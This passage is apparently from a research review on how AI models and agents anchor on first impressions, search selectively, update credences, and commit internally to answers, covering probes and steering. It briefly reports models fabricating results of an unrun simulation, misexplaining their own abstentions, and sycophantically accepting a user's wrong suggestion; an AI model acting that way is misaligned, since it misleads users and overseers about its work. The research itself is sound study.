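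Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on their first explanation. They may be right, but repeating an answer is only a mistake if the later items gave a reason to change it. The evidence in each case began with the group's profile and motives, followed by its techniques and past incidents. If the profile was the most revealing part and many groups use the same techniques, a good reasoner would often settle early and have no reason to change its answer. Similarly, a refund agent that approves a refund after seeing the photograph, and still approves it after five more favourable documents, has not made a mistake.

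The models may also have lacked the knowledge to do better. Their final answers were right only 19.8% of the time on average, and a model that has never learned about a group can't name it however much evidence it receives. Salimi and colleagues also turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of episodes and never got one right, so frequent revision was not a sign of skill.

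Giving the same models all the items at once would help separate these explanations, but AbductionBench runs this task only in instalments. If accuracy in that test were also about 20%, the early answers would have made little difference overall. If it were 50%, something about the instalments would account for the 30-point difference.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instructions at the start. As a control, the study also put all the pieces into a single message. This restored most of the lost performance, so splitting up the text was not the main problem. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a complete solution too early and then rely on it too much.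 The control makes this better evidence that early answers do harm, but the models date from 2025 or before, and the later pieces added requirements rather than evidence that an earlier conclusion was false.

### What the triage models anchored on

Emergency triage seems to be a clear example of models sticking to a first impression. In triage, a nurse questions a patient and rates the urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rate 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by clinicians. The models rated each conversation at five points, starting after four turns, when the patient had stated the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit).

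The researchers scored agreement with the correct ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance agreement, and large errors count more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given a complete written record of the case. They scored lower at every point in the simulated conversations, and seeing more of the conversation barely helped. Removing the turns about the chief complaint changed their scores at every point, while removing later turns made almost no difference.

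However, when Srirag and colleagues moved the chief complaint to the end of the conversation, every model's final score returned to its usual level. The complaint's content seems to have mattered more than its position. Each rating also came from a fresh prompt that left out the earlier ratings, so the models had no early verdict to stick to. They were anchored in the sense that they relied heavily on one kind of evidence, like a refund agent that gives the customer's letter the most weight whether it reads the letter first or last.

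In another test, the models could give a rating or wait at each point. Most gave a rating after a quarter or half of the turns that followed the chief complaint. Three expert clinicians who worked on 50 of the same conversations tended to wait longer. They scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model scored 0.295.

The models did no better when they had the whole conversation, which suggests that waiting would not have helped them. In the four open models, the probability given to the correct rating fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six. The models could still identify warning signs and infer the complaint from the later turns, so they failed at turning those facts into a rating. Turning on built-in reasoning gave one small model a minor gain and didn't help the others.

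### Predicting the next change of credence

All of these experiments needed to know the right answer. Another test does not, because a coherent agent can't predict which way its next document will move it. If the refund agent expected to be more confident after reading the delivery note, it ought to be more confident already. Its credence before reading the note is 0.7. The note has a 69% chance of being favourable, which would raise the credence to 0.913, and a 31% chance of being unfavourable, which would lower it to 0.226. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

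0.69 × 0.913 + 0.31 × 0.226 = 0.70.

Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. If *b* is the agent's present credence and Δ*b* is its next change, then the expected value of Δ*b* is zero whatever the value of *b*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this by fitting a straight line to a model's credences on many questions:

Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b* + ε,

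where β₀ is a constant and ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A coherent agent has an expected score of zero. A positive score means that higher credences tend to be followed by larger upward changes, or smaller downward ones, which is what happens when an agent favours the answer it already prefers.

For example, suppose an agent gives half weight to evidence against whichever answer it thinks more likely. Its average credence after reading the delivery note is 0.770 if it starts at 0.7 and 0.225 if it starts at 0.3. The expected changes are +0.070 and −0.075, so a line through these two points, plotted against starting credence, has a slope of 0.145 / 0.4, or about 0.36.

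He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and rated how confident it sounded. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 without it. On forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero tended to produce less accurate forecasts.

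Random errors in judging the starting credence can't easily explain the positive scores, because overrating a credence makes the next change look too small, which pushes the slope down. A more plausible explanation is that models sound less sure at first than they are, for example 60% when their credence is closer to 80%, and express their full confidence only later. The slope would then be positive even if they had weighed every argument fairly.

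More importantly, the models received no new documents between steps. They were reasoning further about what they already had, so the results suggest that models can become convinced of a view through their own reasoning, not that they resist outside evidence. The score also can't distinguish a coherent agent from one that never changes its credence, because both score exactly zero. A model that ignored everything after the first instalment would therefore pass, so a researcher also has to check that its credence moves when it should.

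### What models can do when they calculate

Models that update poorly in these tests may still be able to update well. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner in invented worlds of protein types. The prompt listed eight types, their starting probabilities, and how likely each experimental result was for each type. After every experiment, the model had to state its new probabilities. Because the researchers generated each world from scratch, the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

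Without built-in reasoning, the models' probabilities were far from correct after a few experiments, and their final probability for the true type was at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal reasoner's. The newer models often picked the right type but were much too confident or not confident enough. With reasoning turned on, three of the newer open models came close to the correct probabilities however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B identified the true type as well as the ideal reasoner did.

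In a harder version, no simple formula gave the probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but without a way to run code, it sometimes reported results from a simulation that never happened. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and did about as well as the ideal reasoner.

Filbry and colleagues gave the models the kind of probabilities that the refund agent has to guess, so the agent could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict. The models also received the starting probabilities and the full list of results each time, so they could calculate the answer from scratch instead of revising their own earlier verdict. A harness that multiplies together a separate likelihood ratio for each document also calculates the answer without using a running verdict.

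### Recovering from a misleading start

If first impressions determined an agent's final answer, an agent that read a misleading document first would rarely recover. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions by searching an environment modelled on Wikipedia, and the researchers controlled what the searches returned. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

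| What the searches returned to Qwen2.5-7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Accurate results throughout | 44.8 |
| A misleading result early, then accurate ones | 39.1 |
| No evidence at all | 22.3 |
| Plausible but wrong results throughout | 9.5 |
| Results from other pages throughout | 4.7 |

An agent that started with a misleading result and then received accurate ones kept about three quarters of the benefit of searching. When the misinformation persisted, the agent did worse than if it had relied on what it already knew.

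The first result still mattered more to some models than to others. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B, which is hard to reconcile with the model's recovery to 39.1. One bad result at the start hurt GPT-4o much less, but its score fell from 65.8 to 2.8 when the misleading results continued.

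These agents could also search again after a bad result, whereas the models in AbductionBench couldn't choose what they read next. The agents answered only after they had finished searching, so recovering from a bad start didn't require them to reverse a verdict they had already stated.

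## Do first impressions change what an agent chooses to read?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what the model read. An agent that searches chooses for itself, so an early leaning can affect which evidence it reads as well as how it weighs that evidence. Suppose the refund agent leans towards approval after seeing the photograph, and the shop keeps thousands of records instead of a folder of six. The agent might search for reports of courier damage and never for the machine's serial number. Even if the inspectors' report appears in the results, the agent might not open it, or might open it and explain the mismatch away.

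A coherent agent could read selectively without biasing its verdict on average, because its expected change in credence is zero whichever file it opens. Selective reading would only make its search less informative. An agent makes a mistake when it searches for favourable documents, finds three, and treats them as a random sample.

### Testing a guess

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "add two each time" and tries only triples like 8-10-12 will hear "yes" every time and never learn that the guess is too narrow.

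In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this game with eleven model configurations and many rules. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that broke it. The configurations found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those that tried to break their guesses more often tended to succeed more often. But turning on built-in reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41% even though a larger share of its triples fitted its guess, so other abilities matter too.

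A test expected to confirm a guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess. The refund agent runs a useful test of this kind when it opens the delivery note expecting support for the claim, because the note might show that the box arrived intact.

### One question, two page orders

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) of Amazon Web Services studied agents that had to find and open documents, which the number game doesn't require. They followed the agents from their first query to their final answer. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of a sentence or two, and invented the people and events so that the models couldn't answer from memory. An agent had one tool that returned up to three search results with short snippets, and another that opened a document in full. Calls to both counted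 towards a fixed budget.

Xiao and Yu tested ten models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model worked on the same question in the same world more than once, with one starting condition changed. Most comparisons used about 200 worlds.

In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, two name Maren Morrow, and the remaining fifteen are irrelevant. The agent's first search always returned one document naming Ashdown, one naming Morrow and an irrelevant one. The Morrow document came first in one run, and the Ashdown document came first in the other.

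Putting the document supporting the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models answer wrongly more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, with 26 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

When the models instead received all five relevant documents in full, without having to search, Xiao and Yu detected no order effect in nine of the ten. The exception was Qwen3-Next, which showed an effect of 7.5 points. This suggests that first impressions matter more when an agent has to search, but Xiao and Yu warn that the two conditions are not matched. The searching agents saw snippets, had to make calls to read more, and might never see all five documents. When the models were given the full documents, the order of the remaining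 documents also varied between runs.

This difference is especially important because the agent had only three calls in this experiment. If it searched once and opened both relevant documents, it had no calls left and had read one document for Ashdown and one for Morrow, which gave it little reason to prefer either. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in one run and answered that the sources conflicted, which seems right. The models given all the text could see that three documents favoured Ashdown and two favoured Morrow. Much of the order effect may therefore come from models breaking a near tie in favour of whatever came first, as the judges did with summaries of similar quality.

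GLM-5's small effect fits this explanation. The model declined to choose in 91% of the runs where the wrong document came first. When it chose, it gave the wrong name at least seven times out of eight. A better-matched comparison would give models the same two documents in full, in both orders, without a search tool.

Opening the document that supported the right answer protected some models from error but not others. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the other document in only 58 of 200 runs, and it never gave the wrong answer in those runs. In the 142 runs where it didn't open that document, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened that document but still gave the wrong answer 66% of the time.

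*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) added one plausible but false article at the top of an agent's first search results, rather than reordering existing documents. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the agent could still reach every truthful article and had up to 100 rounds of tool calls. Agents rarely searched more when sources disagreed. But the false article was both new to the collection and ranked first, so this comparison can't separate the effects of its position and its content.

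### Continuing down a dead end

An agent's earlier work can also influence which direction it searches in next. In another set of worlds, Xiao and Yu asked questions that required following a chain of four documents. For example, the agent had to find which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. Following the curator's delegation and biography led to the answer, while following the event's organizing committee led to a dead end.

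Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu put ten invented search steps along the dead end into its context. For comparison, they used ten steps about irrelevant documents, with the same length and format. They then gave the agent 12 calls of its own and checked whether any of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

Qwen3-Next found the productive route in every run with no history, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant history, and in 23.5% after the dead end. The longer context therefore accounted for 13 percentage points of the drop, and the dead end accounted for another 63.5. Seven other models found the route 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant history. MiniMax M2.5 showed no change. Xiao and Yu couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.

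Describing the earlier work in the prompt as the agent's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference. The models don't seem to have been defending a personal investment, as people sometimes do when they continue a failing project. Handing a stuck search to a fresh copy of the model may therefore not help if the copy also receives the notes. The copy would do better with only the question and a list of established facts.

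### Not found, not opened, or opened and still wrong

In the third set of worlds, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time supported the right author, and three later records supported the wrong one. The agent could make eight calls.

The wrong suggestion made six models less accurate but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because of its missing responses. The search logs show where each of those six first went wrong. The table compares runs without the suggestion to runs with it. An "opposing document" supports the right author.

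| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned an opposing document | Agent opened an opposing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% |

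The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing documents. Qwen3-Next usually found them but didn't open them. The last three models opened them about as often as before, or slightly less, but still got more answers wrong. When MiniMax M2.5 opened an opposing document, it gave the user's wrong answer 45% of the time, compared with 23% when the user had suggested nothing.

The search engine contributed to the GPT-5.6 failures. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries when given the suggestion, up from 14% without it. Searching for a name is a natural way to check a claim about that person, but this engine matches keywords, so it mostly returned documents that contained the name. An engine that searched by meaning might have returned documents on both sides for the same query.

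The suggestion also came from a user, so the models may have treated it as reliable or followed it out of sycophancy. When Xiao and Yu instead asked the models to state their own first hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by only −6 to +9.5 points, and the one detected change was an improvement. This is some reassurance that a model's own first impressions do little harm, but a hypothesis about an invented author before any reading is little more than a guess. The refund agent's leaning is based on the photograph it has seen, so it may be harder to give up.

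### Questions that follow the opening diagnosis

Medical interviews come closer to this, because the first symptoms give the model a real reason to suspect a particular disease. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), models play a doctor who questions a simulated patient with up to four diseases. In one experiment, each of 195 patients had two equally severe diseases and saw the doctor twice, opening with symptoms of a different one each time. GPT-5.6 identified the disease behind the opening symptoms 65% of the time and the other disease 32% of the time.

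Some of this gap is reasonable, since the model started with three symptoms of one disease and none specific to the other. But it could ask up to 20 questions to find the other disease, and it was instructed not to stop after one likely diagnosis.

To test whether the doctor's questions were the cause, Kesmen and colleagues had a separate model call read the transcript after each turn and list the diagnoses it supported. With four open models as doctors, the opening disease first appeared on this list after a median of four questions, and an equally severe second disease after eleven. The gap between the two diseases grew from 8 points at the start to 16 when the doctor stopped, although the second figure is imprecise. Kesmen and colleagues attribute this growth to the doctor's choice of questions, because the reader never saw the doctor's hypotheses. But the reader was also a language model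 that read the opening symptoms first, so it may have favoured them too.

An experiment by Kesmen and colleagues doesn't have this problem. It compared GPT-5.6's questions with those of a decision tree, a fixed procedure that always picks the question that most reduces uncertainty. A simple statistical classifier correctly identified both of a patient's diseases for 73% of patients using the answers to the tree's questions and 46% using the answers to GPT-5.6's, although GPT-5.6 asked nearly three times as many questions. However, the tree had the advantage of being trained on similar patients.

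GPT-5.6 identified both diseases exactly in 17% of the consultations it conducted and in 26% of cases when it received the patient's full record, so poor questions explain only part of its failures. In the main set of patients, forcing it to keep asking questions after it would have stopped mostly added wrong diagnoses.

### Ending the search

An early favourite can also make an agent stop searching before it finds a better option. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in simulated online stores where exactly one product best met the user's request. In the hardest set of tasks, each search covered 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of attempts when the store was neutral. When the store promoted other products through sponsored slots, favourable ranking and similar devices, the agent stopped on the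 first page in all 50 attempts and bought an acceptable but inferior product. It never reached its limit of 250 steps.

Li and colleagues also moved a single inferior product into a sponsored slot on an easier set of tasks. Before the move, agents visited its page in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. Afterward, they visited it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Li and colleagues infer that prominence changed how agents treated the product once they had seen it. Prominence may also have led agents to stop before they reached a better product.

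*DRNoise* (2026) provides a mathematical model of such failures, which treats search as a process that the agent can stop at any step. Suppose the agent has met a false claim. Let *r* be the probability that it obtains evidence refuting the claim before it stops. Let δ₀ be the probability that it gives the false answer without that evidence, and δ₁ the probability that it gives the false answer despite having it. Then

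*P*(false answer) = (1 − *r*)δ₀ + *r*δ₁.

The first term covers agents that never obtain the refutation, and the second covers agents that obtain it and fail to use it.

Now suppose the refutation takes *m* more searches, and the agent has a probability *s* of stopping before each one. If it always gives the false answer when it stops early and never does so after reaching the refutation, then

*P*(false answer) = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ.

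The refund agent might have to find the inspectors' report, then the order record, then the warehouse's list of serial numbers to discover that the customer sent back a different machine. If it has a 20% chance of stopping before each search, it will wrongly approve the claim 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. Raising its budget from 10 searches to 100 doesn't change this, because in those cases the agent has already stopped. If only half its searches make progress, it has more chances to stop, and will find all three records only (0.4 / 0.6)³ = 30% of the time, even with an unlimited budget.

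*DRNoise* shows both kinds of failure in its experiments, though it doesn't measure these probabilities for real agents. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three March shipments on time. The agent can establish the answer only by combining the records, but a false trade review directly names a different supplier. Adding one such document per task lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 points in the four models that did well without it.

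GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches without the false document and 4.5 with it, and the number of tasks in which it gathered a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. With the false document present, it answered 91 tasks correctly when its prompt included all the records and 12 when it had to search for them. Yet in one run on a similar question, the agent named a supplier even though its searches had twice returned a record showing that the supplier had delivered late.

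### What an instruction to read both sides repairs

In the experiment with the wrong suggestion, Xiao and Yu tried adding two instructions for the agent. One was to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open "at least one source supporting each candidate answer you have seen". The table shows the percentage-point changes in how often the agent opened an opposing document, followed by those in accuracy.

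| Model | Main failure | Seek evidence against: opening, accuracy | Read both sides: opening, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not found | +34.0, +30.0 | +20.0, +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not found | +39.5, +40.0 | +21.0, +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | Not opened | +22.5, +23.0 | +4.0, +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | Opened, still wrong | +1.5, +30.1 | +0.5, +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Opened, still wrong | +7.0, −10.5 | +4.0, −12.5 |

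For the two GPT-5.6 models, the instruction to read both sides recovered roughly half as much as the instruction to seek opposing evidence. This may be because the instruction to read both sides covers only candidates the agent has already seen. If an agent's searches return only documents supporting Maren Corvane, it has only one side to read. Qwen3-Next's result is more puzzling, because its main failure was leaving opposing documents unopened, yet telling it to open them hardly helped.

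Telling GLM-5 to seek opposing evidence raised its accuracy by 30 points, more than the suggestion had lowered it, but barely changed how often it opened at least one opposing document. The instruction may have changed how GLM-5 weighed what it read. It may also have led GLM-5 to open more than one opposing document, which this measure wouldn't show.

When told to look for evidence against its leading answer, MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents more often and became less accurate, possibly because a model that weighs evidence badly can abandon a correct answer after looking for evidence against it. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory and don't claim that the stage at which a model fails predicts which instruction will help it.

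General advice to check also had limited effect in *DRNoise*, where telling GPT-5.4 to verify its answer and keep searching raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Warning it about summaries and telling it to rely on the underlying records raised the score to 64 or 67, but such instructions describe the trap in advance.

In the shopping tasks, having agents show that their search was complete helped more than a prompt alone. Li and colleagues gave the agent a fixed list of the user's stated requirements and a tool to call before buying. When calling the tool, the agent was to show from the store's pages that it had covered all the options. With the list and the tool, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 12 of 15 attempts at the hardest tasks. With only a prompt describing the same principles, the figure was 2 of 15, though the prompt nearly doubled the number of steps agents took.

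The shop could similarly have its harness refuse any approval until the agent has opened the order record and the inspectors' report. This would help when the agent doesn't find or open a file, provided the developer knows in advance which files matter. It wouldn't help when the agent reads about the mismatched serial number and approves the refund anyway. The developer has to compare verdicts on claims whose right answer is known to catch that error. If the developer only counted opened files, MiniMax M2.5's extra reading would look like an improvement.

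## When do models settle on an answer internally?

Suppose the refund agent has read the letter and the photograph but hasn't written anything about a verdict yet. It may have suspended judgment, or it may have settled on approval without saying so. Its tool calls and final answer would look the same either way.

A model's abstention is weak evidence that it has no answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models were right about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is the score we would expect if they had the answer to about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. Yet when asked why they had abstained, they nearly always attributed it to the question. Reasoning models can also give an answer after registering internally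 that a question has none, according to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025).

### How to read an answer before the model gives it

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. To build a probe for the refund agent, a researcher would run the agent on many claims, record the activations at one chosen point, and label each record with the verdict the agent eventually gave. The probe is a set of weights **w** fitted so that

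*P*(approve) = σ(**w** · **x**),

where **x** is the recorded activations and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then tests it on new claims. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random approved claim above a random rejected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A second method needs no training. The researcher cuts the model's written reasoning after some sentence, inserts the marker that ends reasoning, adds words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and reads off the answer and its probability. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the answer develops. But *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that in a similar method, the added words can change the model's probabilities. Like McGrath's juror, the model may form an answer only when pressed for one.

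Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, compare the probabilities of the two possible verdicts at every token of a response:

δ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no).

In this study, the model counts as committed once δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% confidence) and doesn't switch sides before the verdict appears. On simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B's verdict appeared after about 37 to 54 tokens, and the model had committed 17 to 31 tokens before that. It also committed early to some wrong answers.

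None of these methods shows that a decision is fixed. A probe may be detecting facts in the prompt that predict the verdict. If the agent ends up approving 80% of claims with a photograph of a crack and rejecting 80% of those without one, a probe that detects only the crack will predict the verdict correctly 80% of the time, before the agent has weighed anything. Researchers can check for this by training a second classifier on the words of the prompt alone.

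Even a real leaning can change. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's answer just before it appeared. The second model reported "walk" in five of the six tested runs that ended in "drive", although its default on unrelated text was "drive". Six runs are very few, and the second model's reports depend on how the question is worded. When the activations included the answer itself, it recovered "walk" in 2 of 16 cases with an open question and in 11 of 16 when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive".

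### Decisions decoded before reasoning begins

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines a decision that agents make constantly, whether to call a tool. The researchers trained probes to predict this decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first word of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.95 in three. The score dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early reading matched the final one more than 80% of the time, so a fair number of decisions may have changed during the reasoning.

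Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the signal affects behaviour. They subtracted the average activations before a "no call" decision from the average before a "call" decision. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activations should push it towards calling a tool, and subtracting it should push it away. This technique, called steering, flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the percentages for the strongest push, with 100 examples in each cell.

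| Model | When2Call: call prevented | When2Call: call induced | BFCL: call prevented | BFCL: call induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

Steering in an unrelated direction changed none of the decisions. When steering did change a decision, the written reasoning often justified the new one. For example, when asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

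However, the push continued while the model reasoned and answered, so these flips show only that the direction found at the start can influence the decision at some point, not that the decision was already made by then. The prompt may also make the decision much easier to predict. Some prompts offer no tools, and a probe that detects this can predict that the model won't call one.

Early decoding of a model's answer works best when the model doesn't need to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five models just before they began reasoning about four kinds of yes-or-no question. The probes scored 0.988 or higher on spotting anachronisms, where reasoning added little accuracy on average, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most.

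Cox and colleagues also tested whether the early answers could still change. Deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms, which had been the easiest to decode in advance. Likewise, a refund agent whose approval can be decoded after it sees the photograph might still reverse that decision after reading the inspectors' report.

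### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a model's reasoning where its answer forms. They gave three open models problems in mathematics, logic and science, and forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's confidence in the answer it gives when stopped after sentence *i*. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

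The change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b, the model studied most closely, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, the model often held a different answer, with an average confidence of 0.69, and then dropped it. Responses with such intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those without. After the boundary, confidence in the final answer stayed high, even though the rest of the reasoning often included doubts and rechecks. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

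Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the first test also removed everything after the boundary, where the model might have caught the errors. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed. So a model can still respond to what the later steps contain, even though those steps have almost no effect when unaltered.

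The study also left out every problem that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so it provides little evidence about the questions on which Cox and colleagues detected models' answers in advance. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered both kinds of question, using DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. On a general knowledge test, probes and forced answers often revealed the final choice near the start of the reasoning, well before another model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually, and in DeepSeek-R1 it became apparent in the written reasoning at about the same pace.

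Boppana and colleagues also show that a probe's confidence can be high before the model has settled on an answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python, it first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At the 38th step, the model noticed that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to the Python 3 answer.

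### A decision that appears only at the end

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found that a model settled on its answer much later. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 for a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's score was still between 0.64 and 0.68 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but it was 0.976 at the end.

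The content of the reasoning also affected the model's decisions. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, so the first half of the real reasoning preserved some decisions that the filler changed. Disrupting the reasoning in any way pushed the model towards speaking, so without the filler test Mendi and Bent would have overestimated the effect of the content.

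The difference from the tool-calling study could come from the task. Seeing whether a prompt includes a suitable tool is often much easier than deciding whether to speak or stay silent. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. It couldn't make this decision well without reasoning, so a late decision fits the pattern Cox and colleagues found.

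Training also affects when a model settles on an answer. After Mendi and Bent trained the same model to give its decision directly, a probe could read that decision from the prompt with a score of 0.997. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b also settled at very different points on the same problems.

A third possibility is that the decision was present midway through the reasoning but the probe missed it. Mendi and Bent's probes read one token at a time. Boppana and colleagues found that such probes did little better than chance across a long chain of reasoning, while probes that combined many tokens could recover the answer. The dip in the tool-calling study may have the same cause. Probes at the end of the reasoning carry the opposite risk, because the model may have just written "so I should stay silent" and the probe could detect that sentence instead of the process that led to it. Mendi and Bent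 also sampled only four positions in 196 cases. When they used full conversations instead of three-line excerpts, they found a modest early signal that the text alone didn't explain.

The task probably accounts for much of the difference, since three of these studies link early answers to questions that need little reasoning. To separate the task's effect from the probe's, a study would have to use the same model and the same kinds of probe on both tasks.

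### Similar states across repeated runs

The experiments so far follow a model as it reasons about a fixed prompt. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied agents that were still searching for evidence. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for and retrieve documents. At each step they recorded the activations **h** at the last token the agent had written, and compared every pair of runs:

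similarity = average of cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ) over all pairs of runs *i* and *j*.

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction. Mehta and Datta call high similarity "representational commitment." Their design can't show whether a commitment is premature, because they compare separate runs and never observe a model rejecting a correction within a single run.

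Mehta and Datta measured how much each question's ten runs varied in length by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by the mean. Questions with more similar activations at the fourth step had less variable run lengths, with a correlation of −0.35. Similarity therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions in this measure. They found this step and layer by scanning 55 step and layer combinations, but the correlation remained significant after correcting for the number tested. The correlation was also negative in two other models, and it was stronger (−0.83) when Llama answered a different set of questions.

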